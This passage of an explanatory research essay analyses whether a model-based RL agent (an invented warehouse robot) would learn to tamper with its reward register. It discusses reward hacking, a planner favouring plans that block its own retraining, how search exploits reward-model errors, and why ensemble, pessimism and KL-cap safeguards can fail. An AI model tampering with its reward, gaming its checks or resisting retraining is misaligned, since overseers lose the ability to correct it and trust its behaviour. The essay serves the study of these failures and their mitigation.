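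### Correct for predicting the log

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, grant that an AI would presumably have no chance to tamper during training, but argue that it could later reason about tampering and reinterpret its past rewards as the output of a particular mechanism. They call this the "uniquely *correct*" way to generalise.

The argument concerns an agent that has earned rewards by fulfilling many different requests. A simple learner associates reward with doing what people ask. A learner that has a model of its own implementation can detect that in every case a memory location received a high value. It could then infer that writing to that location is enough to perform perfectly on every future task. Tampering would even yield more reward than the tasks, because the agent would receive the maximum reward at every step, including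 steps when it could not satisfy any request.

Generalising this way is correct if the standard is predicting the log entry, but wrong if the standard is the original camera program or what the designers intended. Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that their argument concerns an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously. Such an agent has already adopted the standard of predicting the log entry.

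Training also applies that standard, but only to transitions in the log. The argument therefore shows what a learner should predict if the goal is to forecast the log, but not whether regression on untampered data produces a head that makes that prediction.

Even the forecast is no longer unique once training ends. Bengio and colleagues point out that a trained agent keeps pursuing the rewards its training led it to expect, even if no rewards arrive in deployment. Suppose the warehouse operator switches off the learning software, so that nothing copies the register any more. The robot could generalize from its past rewards by predicting "the value in the register" or "the value the software would have copied if nobody had interfered". Both match every entry in the old log, but only the first gives a high score to writing 100 to the register.

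Bengio and colleagues compare the agent to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. Once it has grown and understands its own strength, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands. But bears like fish before any training, and stolen fish taste the same to them as earned fish. The robot's head has no built-in preference for a 1 in a memory cell. Any weight it gives the register has to come from training, and the argument was supposed to establish how much weight that is.

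They also acknowledge that an AI would need to understand computing and machine learning well to foresee that tampering would work. A world model first trained on text and code might have that understanding, but a network trained only on warehouse footage would be unlikely to.

### Counting bits

The memory-location argument appeals to simplicity, since one location explains the rewards for every task. *Description length* makes this measurable. It is the number of bits in the shortest description of a hypothesis in some fixed language. A learner that prefers short descriptions can give a hypothesis of $L$ bits a starting weight proportional to $2^{-L}$, so that each extra bit halves the weight. If the proximal and distal hypotheses fit the log equally well, then

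$$\frac{P(\text{proximal})}{P(\text{distal})}=2^{\,L_{\text{distal}}-L_{\text{proximal}}}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that it takes 20 bits to describe each kind of task that earns reward and 300 bits to describe the register, because that description has to pick out a computer, a program and a memory cell.

| Kinds of rewarded task | Bits for the list of tasks | Bits for the register | Shorter hypothesis |
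|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 300 | Distal, by 280 |
| 15 | 300 | 300 | Neither |
| 50 | 1,000 | 300 | Proximal, by 700 |

A robot that only shelves boxes would overwhelmingly favour the distal hypothesis. A general-purpose assistant would favour the register just as strongly if it had to list its fifty tasks separately, but the phrase "what the operator asked for" covers them all. If that phrase takes 150 bits, it is 150 bits shorter than the description of the register. A learner that knows enough about computers to identify the register probably also knows enough about people to understand a request. If its earlier training shortens the description of the register to 40 bits and the phrase to 30, the distal hypothesis is ahead by only 10 bits, or odds of about 1,000 to 1.

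The table also leaves out the bits needed to predict when the register changes. The learner can't use the register to predict reward without them, and to predict that a particular job will put a 1 there, it still needs the rules for all fifty tasks. If its world model already contains those rules, perhaps because it has to predict the digit on the monitor, the proximal hypothesis only has to point to the register, which takes 300 bits. Otherwise the proximal hypothesis takes 1,300 bits in total, and the plain list is shorter again.

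If the world model does contain the rules, the learner can also briefly describe reward as the output of the original reward function, which is whatever those rules give for the scene in front of the camera. This description fits the log as well as the one based on the register, and it may be at least as short. It predicts a reward of 0 for writing 100 to the register while the shelf is empty.

Mistakes in the log complicate the comparison further. Suppose the camera program missed 200 of 10,000 deliveries. A learner that predicts reward from boxes on shelves has to record which deliveries earned nothing, which takes about 1,400 bits if the misses look random. It might need only 50 if it finds that they all happened in poor light. Neither the register hypothesis nor the hypothesis that reward follows the camera program's output has to record the misses separately. These mistakes therefore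 count against the hypothesis the designers intended, but they don't favour tampering over the camera hypothesis.

All these lengths depend on the language used for the descriptions, as Goodman's point about "green" and "grue" suggests. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but that number could easily exceed the differences between lengths in the table.

Cohen claims only that the register won't be an enormously more complicated explanation for an agent that already has to understand computers and cameras to do its work. His argument doesn't need it to be the simpler one. On Hear This Idea, he discusses making it more complicated by giving staff a button that means "this reward doesn't count". The distal hypothesis would stay the same, but the proximal one would have to add "unless someone has pressed the button". He would like people to study whether enough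 such devices could make an agent disregard the proximal hypothesis. They might not, because a phrase like "the number that the software keeps" could cover all the devices at once, just as "what the operator asked for" covers all the tasks.

### What a trained network finds simple

Which explanation of past reward a reward head learns depends on its architecture, starting weights and training procedure, and on the features that the encoder supplies. The head doesn't compute description lengths. No program can find the shortest description of arbitrary data, and gradient descent doesn't search for it.

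The two kinds of simplicity are somewhat connected. In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues gave small networks random weights and recorded which function each one computed on seven-bit strings. Functions with short descriptions, as estimated by a compression algorithm, came up far more often than complicated ones. Damien Teney and colleagues reported in *Neural Redshift* (2024) that this preference for simple functions depends on components such as ReLUs and isn't a property of neural networks in general. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Chris Mingard and colleagues weakened it by changing the spread of the starting weights.

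A network's preference for simplicity can also make it ignore useful information. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) describes an experiment with pictures made of two halves, one showing a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other a car or a truck. Either half was enough to determine the label. The trained networks relied almost entirely on the digit, and their performance fell to about chance when the researchers scrambled which digit went with which vehicle. If a monitor in the warehouse shows the register as a 0 or a 1, while recognising a finished task takes careful analysis of the scene, the same preference would favour predicting reward from the register.

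What matters to the head is how easily it can compute a feature from the latent state, and that can differ a lot from the length of a description. The linear head shows the difference exactly. Suppose there are $n$ kinds of task, each with its own "task done" feature, and the register feature turns on with all of them. All features have the same scale. Gradient descent from zero again finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gives the register a weight of

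$$w_g=\frac{n}{n+1}$$

and each task feature a weight of $1/(n+1)$. With one task this is the familiar even split. With fifty, the register has a weight of 0.98, so the 15 tampered steps total 14.7 and easily beat the 2 from ordinary work. The register gains weight because every task strengthens it, while each task feature is strengthened only by its own task. This is the memory-location argument in a form that applies to a head with no understanding of computers.

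If we add a feature for "the operator's request is fulfilled", which also turns on with every task, the linear head gives it and the register equal weights of about 0.495. Tampering still scores 7.4 over 15 steps, about half its score without the new feature. In the bit count, by contrast, the matching phrase had a 150-bit advantage over the register, which left the register with almost no weight.

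As before, the result depends on whether the encoder provides the register as a feature, and at what scale. A deeper head might rely almost entirely on one feature, as the two-layer example did, and that feature could be the request.

### An agent with two hypotheses and a head with one function

The agent that Cohen and colleagues analyse can keep both hypotheses and weigh them. Suppose it gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 0.1, and tampering would bring a reward of 1 per step if that hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. The expected reward is

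$$0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0=0.1 \text{ per step}.$$

That is twice as good as an ordinary plan worth 0.05 per step, so the agent tampers on a slow day even though it predicts that tampering will probably earn nothing. On a normal day, when deliveries are also worth 0.1 per step, tampering scores 1.5 and the ordinary plan scores 2, so the agent does not tamper.

If the proximal hypothesis has a probability of 0.1, the distal hypothesis is only about three bits shorter. The gaps of hundreds of bits in the table would make the agent practically certain of one hypothesis. But if reward is uncapped, tampering can have the higher expected reward even when the proximal hypothesis is much less probable. Each extra bit of description halves the probability of the proximal hypothesis, and each extra bit of storage in the register doubles the number that the robot can write. With a 64-bit register, writing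 the largest possible number gives a higher expected total than making deliveries even if the proximal hypothesis is 66 bits longer. Deliveries have the higher expected total if the gap is 280 bits, or if reward is capped at 1 and the gap is more than about three bits.

Each of the reward heads described earlier instead stores a single function, which may be the shelf head, the register head or something between them. When the same input appears in the log with different rewards, regression trains a head to output their average. But the tampered state doesn't appear in the log, so nothing trains the head to output 0.1 there.

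Suppose one training run in ten produces a register head and the other nine produce shelf heads. Nine of the robots will never tamper, even on slow days. The tenth will expect 15 from the tampered steps and will go to the keyboard even when deliveries are going well. If the developers averaged the outputs of all ten heads, they would get 0.1 per tampered step, and the robot would behave like the agent with two hypotheses.

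A single network might still do something like weighing hypotheses internally. On Hear This Idea, Cohen says that a sufficiently advanced network would somehow have to. A network could learn to do this by training on many tasks in which the source of reward keeps changing and earlier rewards reveal the current source. The robot's log comes from one warehouse with one reward channel, so a head trained on it would gain nothing from being able to compare explanations.

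### Objections from how reward shapes an agent

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, rejects the idea that reinforcement learning normally produces agents whose main aim is reward. He argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. An agent that gets reward when it puts rubbish in a bin is processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so training strengthens its tendency to deal with rubbish. If it later learns that a button controls the reward, Turner sees no reason why it would start trying to get the button pressed, since it has never acted for that purpose. Similarly, nobody would expect an agent that had always worked in a blue room to pursue blue walls.

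He also answers the argument that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training that favours reward also favours reaching red objects. This is a good reason to doubt that training must produce a preference for the register, but it doesn't give us reason to expect a preference for the shelf.

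Turner adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who pursue genetic fitness above all. Cohen answers on Hear This Idea that evolution can only test traits on real lives, whereas an algorithm with a learned world model can improve a policy on imagined situations. Evolution has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example, but an algorithm could simulate a world that contains them. This answer is weaker for the robot. Its world model can simulate the keyboard and the register, but the simulated reward comes from the reward head, and the dispute is about what the head outputs in that state.

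In September 2023, Turner added a note to *Reward is not the optimization target* limiting the post to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour from the rewards it receives without planning through a world model. Elsewhere in the post, he writes that he had also considered a few model-based designs and thought the key lessons carried over, although the design would affect which values an agent develops.

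Unlike Turner's rubbish collector, the warehouse robot picks plans because they have the highest predicted reward, and it does so from the beginning of training. Nobody therefore has to explain how it came to base its choices on reward predictions. Turner's doubt still applies to what those predictions depend on. The head may have learned to predict reward from boxes, from the register or from some other cue that was always present, and his argument gives no particular reason to think it was the register.

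Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argues that reward is not a very natural concept for a trained system to adopt as a goal. An agent typically receives video or text while it acts, and the reward goes separately to the training software. The concept is also hard to apply outside training. He points out that people care about pleasure and pain, which they experience directly, and hardly at all about how their brains' reward centres connect to other brain regions. He thinks very long training might produce an agent that pursues reward, but he expects it to learn other goals first.

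Developers train a reward head to predict reward, but the head can do this without any concept of reward, as long as its input contains something that reliably accompanies reward. The training target therefore doesn't settle Ngo's objection, which is strongest in a warehouse without a monitor, where the robot never observes the register and may not represent it. With a monitor, the register's value is a digit on a screen, which is about as concrete as a box, and the head can depend on that digit without representing what a register is or what the number is for.

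Cohen's main reply to Turner returns to the unfamiliar video games. He suggests dropping the word "reward" and asking what the agent treats as evidence about its goal. An agent that has to work out its goal as it goes along must treat some observation as evidence, and every observation reaches it through a physical channel it could interfere with. He also says on Hear This Idea that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same agent. He prefers the first description because it shows the agent must have had a very strong initial preference for one explanation of its rewards.

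This reply shows that a versatile agent has to learn from a signal, but an agent can do that without pursuing the signal. People learn new video games by watching the score, yet most wouldn't think they had won if they edited it. They pursue something closer to the score they would have earned without cheating. That goal fits their experience just as well, and it lets them use the score as evidence while giving no credit for a false one. The robot's equivalent is a head that reproduces the original camera program's output.

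An agent with such a goal would also have no use for Cohen's experiment. It could predict that writing 1 to the register would put a 1 in the log and still choose not to do it, just as a person can be sure a drug would feel good and still decline it. The experiment matters to an agent that is uncertain about its goal and uses the logged number to decide what the goal is. Cohen expects advanced agents to be like this because an agent that becomes certain of one explanation, when others fit equally well, will do badly in situations where the explanations predict different rewards.

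The experiment also requires the agent to see the result. Cohen acknowledges that an agent that receives no rewards after deployment can't correct itself this way, though he expects such agents to be of limited use in some settings. If the warehouse operator stops all training before the robot starts work, writing 1 to the register adds nothing to the log, so the head's score for the tampered state stays where training on untampered data left it.

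## What happens when a planner searches for the highest score

A planner that picks the plan with the highest score will often pick one that the reward head overrates, even if the head's errors on unfamiliar plans average out to zero. The plans that the head underrates don't offset this, because the planner passes over them. Search therefore pushes the robot towards unfamiliar plans, even if their scores are arbitrary. This doesn't establish whether search also pushes the robot towards tampering.

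### The best of a million scores

Scale the scores so that the best ordinary plan scores 1, and suppose the head predicts this accurately because the log is full of deliveries. Suppose also that every unfamiliar plan is really worth 0.3 to the designers, and that the head's score for each one is off by an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 0.2. Only about one unfamiliar plan in 4,300 then scores above 1, but a planner can look at a lot of plans:

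| Unfamiliar plans considered | Expected highest score | Chance that at least one beats the ordinary plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 1.07 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | almost 100% |

The winning plan in the last row is worth 0.3, like all the others, so the head's score for it is 0.97 too high. The head's average error over the million plans is still close to zero.

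The highest score rises slowly with the number of plans, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, so the size of the errors matters more than the amount of search. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected highest score among a million plans is 0.79, whereas with a standard deviation of 0.3 it is 1.05 among just 100 plans.

A planner also gets many chances to find an overrated plan. If it considered 80 unfamiliar plans per move, a tenth of the simulations MuZero runs in board games, at least one would outscore the ordinary plan on about 2 percent of moves. Over a hundred moves, the chance of this happening at least once would be 84 percent. That figure is too pessimistic because it assumes the head's errors are independent from move to move, when the robot often faces similar choices and uses the same head. For the same reason, replanning doesn't fix an overestimate. If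 the head overrates lying on the floor behind the shelf, it will probably still overrate it one step later.

### Corrections that come too late

Developers could let the robot try its overrated plans, have someone judge the results, and retrain the head. We generously assume that this judge is always right but too expensive to consult about every plan. In the example, about 233 of the million unfamiliar plans score above 1. If their errors are independent, correcting one doesn't affect the others, so the robot tries all 233, starting with the most overrated.

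That might be acceptable if each attempt only results in a missed delivery. But if one of the 233 plans burns down the warehouse, the robot will eventually try it, and the judge's low score will come only after the fire. An agent that learns only by trial and error might cause a small fire first and learn from it, whereas a planner with a good world model can go straight to the plan that causes the large one.

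A capable planner might also foresee the retraining. Retraining would stop the robot from carrying out plans that its current head scores highly, so a plan that also prevents retraining could score even higher.

Instead of sampling plans, an agent that could read the head's weights could calculate which latent state gets the highest predicted reward, then look for actions that lead there. Researchers do something similar with image classifiers by adjusting an image until the "Dalmatian" score is as high as possible. The resulting image has some dog-like texture but doesn't look like a photograph of a dog.

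The highest-scoring state could still be a good one. A reward head with a good inductive bias might give its highest scores to states close to those the designers want, and larger models might be more robust. But the head has to avoid large overestimates everywhere the planner can reach, and a low average error doesn't guarantee that.

### Errors that similar plans share

Assuming that errors are independent exaggerates the effect of search. A smooth head gives nearly the same score to typing a command with the left gripper as with the right. If the million unfamiliar plans fall into 200 groups, and all plans in a group share one error, the planner is searching over only 200 independent errors. The expected highest score among these plans is then 0.85, and the chance that any of them outscores the ordinary plan is about 5 percent.

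Errors could also be shared across all unfamiliar plans, for example if a head overrates anything strange. If three-quarters of the variance is shared, the best of a million unfamiliar plans scores 0.79 on average. But in about 11 percent of training runs, the shared error is large enough for an unfamiliar plan to score highest. The outcome then depends more on which head training happened to produce than on how long the planner searches.

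Shared errors leave fewer overestimates, but a planner can find each one more easily. TD-MPC2's planner, for example, can gradually climb a broad hill in the head's output, but it would find an isolated spike only if a sample landed there.

How much one outcome tells a learner about others is also the crux of a recent theoretical argument. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises an imperfect proxy for what its designers want. In their simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, independently of the others. For the agent to reach a safe outcome with probability $V^\dagger$, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the designers' preferences:

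$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^\dagger\,\big\|\,\bar V\big).$$

Here $\bar V$ is the share of attainable outcomes that are safe, and $p_{\text{att}}$ is the chance that any particular outcome is attainable. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, the designers want a safe outcome half the time, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The proxy then needs about 4 million bits of information. If the chance of being attainable is one in a trillion, it needs 4 trillion bits, or about 500 gigabytes. It needs this much because the designers can't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to be accurate for a great many outcomes.

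Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which all outcomes in a group have the same reward, and they argue that the requirement would stay very large for something like an advanced coding agent. It might be small for tampering alone, because the single fact "no reward for any state in which the robot wrote the register" covers every tampered state. But the head can't learn that fact from a log without tampering.

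### Finding an overrated plan is not the same as finding a tampering plan

With enough search, a planner will find something the head overrates if the head's errors are large enough. People often infer from this that the planner will tamper, but that conclusion also requires a reason why tampering in particular would score highest.

If every unfamiliar plan has the same distribution of errors, each is equally likely to score highest. If 1,000 of the million unfamiliar plans involve tampering, the chance that the highest-scoring plan is one of them is 0.1 percent. In the other 99.9 percent of cases, the robot does something else that the designers don't want, such as balancing a box on its camera.

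Marklund and colleagues make a similar distinction about catastrophes in general. Designers can usually patch a proxy to rule out any particular failure they have thought of, and "no single bad outcome is inevitable". But the researchers think there are too many possible failures to list.

Several things could raise tampering's share, and shared features are probably the most important. If the head gives the register some weight, tampering plans have a higher average predicted score. If that average is 0.5 instead of 0.3, a tampering plan scores highest in about 8 percent of cases, even though only one plan in a thousand involves tampering. If the average is 0.7, a tampering plan usually scores highest.

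The robot may also be able to tamper easily in many different ways. Once it is at the keyboard, it can write any of an enormous number of values, each leading to a different state. This gives the planner many more chances to find a state that the head scores too high only if the head's errors vary from one value to the next, and a smooth head's errors might hardly vary.

A plan's score also depends on how long an overestimate lasts. If the predictor overestimates the reward in a tampered state, the error is added at every remaining step, whereas a falling box is unusual for only one or two steps. But many harmless states also last, and a repeated overestimate would add just as much to the score of a plan that leaves the robot lying motionless under a shelf.

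Search therefore strengthens the arguments from features and simplicity where they apply, because if tampering plans score modestly higher on average, one of them is much more likely to be the highest-scoring plan. If they don't score higher on average, search alone gives little reason to expect tampering rather than some other odd behaviour.

### Errors in the world model and the value head

The planner's score also depends on the world model and the value head, and both can be wrong about the same unfamiliar plans. If the value head adds an independent error of the same size as the reward head's, the combined standard deviation rises from 0.2 to 0.28, and the expected best score among 100 unfamiliar plans rises from 0.80 to 1.01. If the two errors are perfectly correlated, the expected best score is 1.30.

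The errors of the reward and value heads are probably correlated to some extent, because both heads take the same latent state as input and, in DreamerV3, the value head learns partly from the reward head's predictions.

A plan can also score too high because the world model is wrong, even when the reward head is right. The model might predict that an impossible throw lands the box on the shelf, and the reward head would correctly give that imagined delivery a 1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns of models that hallucinate profitable transitions in unknown regions. A planner that selects for such mistakes may choose a tampering plan that wouldn't work, for instance because the keyboard is locked. The robot would still go to the keyboard and try, but the value in the register wouldn't change.

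### What stronger selection did to reward models

Experiments with language models have measured how selection exploits reward models trained on people's comparisons of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters so they could check the true score of any answer. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers set aside a tenth for testing and used the rest to train proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

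They then generated $n$ answers to each prompt and kept the one the proxy liked best. As $n$ grew, the gold score of the chosen answer first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score with the formula

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\tfrac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $d^2$ is the KL divergence between the selected answers and the original ones. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. If the peak came at $n=100$, for example, the chosen answers would be no better than unselected ones at about five million. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more selection.

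Gao and colleagues mostly blame the fall on answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where a feature such as length no longer goes along with quality. The warehouse example has this kind of fall built in, because the search moves from deliveries worth 1 to unfamiliar plans worth 0.3. Independent noise can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus unrelated bell-shaped noise with the same variance, half of any increase in the proxy score is a real increase in the gold score, so selecting more strongly for the proxy score never makes the answers worse on average.

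Gao and colleagues' experiments did not include models that actively manipulate the proxy, which is the case closest to tampering. They thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the trends might break down for stronger ones.

A newer study asks how much more selection a proxy can stand when it has more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement from selection that grows as

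$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\;K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developers allow. They tested how the best achievable gold score depends on $M$, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the square root of $\ln M$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\ln M$ did almost as well, at 99.0 percent, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth.

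Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only about 40 percent, so more data of the same kind allows only slightly more selection. The robot is worse off because extra deliveries add no examples of tampering.

### Subtracting the disagreement

*Pessimism* lowers a plan's score in proportion to the model's uncertainty about it. Developers can estimate the uncertainty with an *ensemble*, which is several heads trained on the same log from different random starting weights. The heads agree about deliveries but may disagree where the log leaves the score open. The planner then ranks plans by

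$$\text{mean of the heads' scores}-\lambda\times\text{standard deviation of the heads' scores},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how cautious the robot is. Here are five heads' scores for four plans, with the results for two values of $\lambda$:

| Plan | Scores from five heads | Mean | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delivery | 1.00, 0.98, 1.02, 1.01, 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
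| Tampering that one head overrates | 1.27, 0.20, 0.45, 0.10, 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.06 | −0.36 |
| Tampering that every head overrates | 1.30, 1.20, 1.25, 1.35, 1.25 | 1.27 | 1.22 | 1.17 |
| A useful new route | 1.60, 0.90, 1.30, 1.10, 1.60 | 1.30 | 1.02 | 0.75 |

A robot with only the first head would prefer the first tampering plan to an ordinary delivery. With five heads, the plan scores far below the delivery even without a penalty, because the other four heads don't make the same error. Averaging also helps under heavy search. If all errors are independent between heads, averaging five heads reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.2 to 0.09, and the expected highest score among a million unfamiliar plans falls from 1.27 to 0.73.

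Shared errors are much harder to remove. If half the variance is common to all five heads, the best of a million plans has a mean score of 1.05, higher than the delivery's. Even infinitely many heads would only lower it to 0.99. Subtracting the disagreement among the five heads lowers the best score to about 0.95. This reduction is smaller than one might expect because the planner now also favours plans that the heads happen to score similarly.

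Pessimism became a standard tool in *offline* reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded data and can't try things out. *MOPO* (2020) subtracts a penalty for the world model's uncertainty from each predicted reward. In its tests, penalties based on ensemble disagreement and penalties based on the models' own predicted variance both did much better than no penalty. *MOReL* (2020) is stricter. If the world models' predictions for an action differ by more than a threshold, the planner treats the action as unknown, gives it a large negative reward and ends the simulation there.

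Both methods assume that the reward function is known, as *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, and they penalise uncertainty about the next state. Suppose the robot's world models all correctly predict that typing the command puts 100 in the register. The plan then gets no penalty, however much a set of reward heads would disagree about its reward. *MOBODY* (2025) describes a newer method that does learn its reward function, but its penalty still comes from disagreement among seven models of the next state. To catch tampering whose effects the world models predict correctly, the penalty has to include disagreement among reward heads.

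### When the whole ensemble is wrong

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models for language. They pretrained five copies of a model from different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out data from the same source, the 25 had nearly the same accuracy, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. But when two models pretrained from different seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

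On a summarisation task, ensembles of reward models chose better summaries than a single model did, as judged by a larger reward model that compared the chosen summaries with unselected ones. Summaries chosen by a single model won 85.3 percent of the time. Five models that differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3 percent, and five that also differed in pretraining raised it to 90 percent. Subtracting the models' disagreement from their average score made little difference compared with using the average alone.

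Eisenstein and colleagues also found mistakes that all the reward models shared. After training against an ensemble, a dialogue model wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8 percent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with few claims is rarely wrong. They suggest that the reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data, in which case their agreement can be mistaken for confidence.

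Linear reward heads that start from zero are an extreme case of this. They all output 0.5 after the robot writes a 1, so their disagreement is exactly zero. Pessimism protects against scores that vary between training runs, but not against a bias that every run shares. The arguments from shared features and simplicity are both reasons to expect such a bias.

Work from 2025 and 2026 hasn't removed this weakness. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys ensembles that need less compute and are more varied, including some that average the models' weights, and stresses that a single reward model can still inherit systematic biases. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which several language models judged a model's answers to school mathematics problems. Their combined reward changed more smoothly during training than a single judge's, but late in training it kept rising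 while the share of correct answers fell, as it had with one judge. The model had apparently found ways to get high scores from all the judges for wrong answers.

### Searching less, and the price of caution

Developers can instead limit how far the planner moves from behaviour they trust. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, even a proxy with very little information can improve on the starting behaviour if the agent optimises it weakly enough. Limiting the search also helps in the warehouse example, where a planner picks an overrated plan 2 percent of the time if it considers only 100 unfamiliar plans, but nearly always if it considers a million.

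A common way to set the limit is to cap the KL divergence between the agent's behaviour and a trusted *base policy*. If the head's errors on plans from the base policy are bell-shaped around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, a cap of $K$ limits the average overestimate of the chosen plans to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, by an inequality that Aouad and colleagues use in their proof. With $\sigma=0.2$, $K$ would have to be at least 6.1 to allow an average overestimate of 0.7, which is enough to raise the score of a plan worth 0.3 to that of a delivery.

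However, a cap on the average doesn't forbid any particular plan. If the base policy would tamper once in a million times, a robot with a cap of 6 can still tamper on nearly half of all occasions, provided it otherwise behaves normally. The cap also depends on how accurately the base policy estimates the probability of tampering. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that KL caps become unreliable for advanced agents when the base policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted policy would do. They fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the problem could plausibly arise in practice, though they consider present systems too weak to show it exactly as the theory describes.

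Another option is to train a detector that rejects plans leading to states that are too unfamiliar. This is easier than predicting reward, because the detector doesn't have to estimate what a state is worth. If it missed one unfamiliar plan in 10,000, and its misses were independent of the reward head's errors, it would almost certainly catch all 233 overrated plans. But the planner would also be searching for plans the detector misses, and tampering that changes only a digit on a monitor might not register as unfamiliar.

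All these methods also discourage plans that the designers would welcome. In the table, the new route scores higher than an ordinary delivery with $\lambda=1$ and lower with $\lambda=2$. But every value of $\lambda$ that allows the new route also allows the tampering that all five heads overrate. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert-level performance even when the recorded data include it.

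The best setting is hard to find in advance. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the best penalty weight and planning horizon differ between tasks, and are often far from those in the original MOPO experiments. Developers usually choose such settings by measuring performance on the task. If they tune the robot on deliveries alone, they will see every delivery lost to too much caution, but they won't see whether $\lambda$ is high enough to stop the robot from tampering.

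## Experiments on reward models that meet tampering for the first time

The tampering scores so far come from calculations about an invented robot. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested trained reward models in a similar position in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. They trained each model on data free of *reward hacking*, in which an agent raises its observed reward while doing worse at the intended task. They then put agents in versions of the tasks where hacking was possible. In one comparison, they stopped training the reward model before the agent could encounter a hack, so the model had to extrapolate.

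### Seven tasks with an unseen source of reward

Four of the tasks are *gridworlds*, simple puzzles in which an agent moves from square to square. The other three use simulated robots.

| Task | What the designers want | What earns reward wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upward | A cell that pays +5 at each press |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a punishment cell | Crossing the cell when no supervisor is present |
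| Tomato Watering | Water tomatoes | A bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Put diamonds, not rocks, in a goal area | A switch that changes the reward for a rock from −1 to +10 |
| Reacher | Move the tip of a robot arm to a target | Holding the tip in a small region for 15 steps, which pays +50 |
| Ant | Run forward | Hitting the ground hard at speed, which sets off a faulty sensor |
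| HalfCheetah | Run forward | Running fast with the front tip low, which sets off a faulty sensor |

For the gridworlds, the researchers collected training data in a safe version of each task, without the hack. In Rocks and Diamonds, for example, they removed the switch. For the robots, they collected data from random movements in the full version, because these rarely trigger the hack. The reward model is a small network with two hidden layers that takes a state and an action as input. The researchers fitted it to the observed rewards by regression, as developers do with a reward head.

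The main experiments test a filter built on this model. When an observed reward differs from the prediction by more than a threshold, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the new transition and one without it. It then uses the current reward model and value function to score how each copy would behave. If the copy trained with the transition scores lower, the method discards the transition. This is a practical version of current-reward-function optimization. Agents with the filter eventually performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward in all seven tasks, while agents without it hacked the reward.

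The filter works only after some training on the task without the hack. In Box Moving, the filter had no effect without training in the safe version. Some runs avoided the hack after 100 steps of that training and all did after 300, before most had learned the best policy for the safe version.

The filter also needs a reward model that gives the hack a low score. Suppose the warehouse robot had the register head and wrote 100 to the register. The log would record 100 and the head would predict 100, so the filter would find no discrepancy and admit the transition without a check. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may admit harmful updates if the model already gives high scores to the wrong thing.

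### Freezing the reward model

The comparison most relevant to the question removes the filter. The researchers froze the reward model at the end of the initial training and let the agent keep learning from the frozen model's predictions instead of the observed rewards. The agent kept every transition, including any in which it hacked. The researchers had to freeze the model because, without a filter, further training would have taught it to predict the bonus.

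In five of the seven tasks (Box Moving, Rocks and Diamonds, Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah), these agents matched agents trained on the true reward over ten runs. In those tasks, the frozen model's scores for unfamiliar states were good enough to keep the agent working on what the designers wanted.

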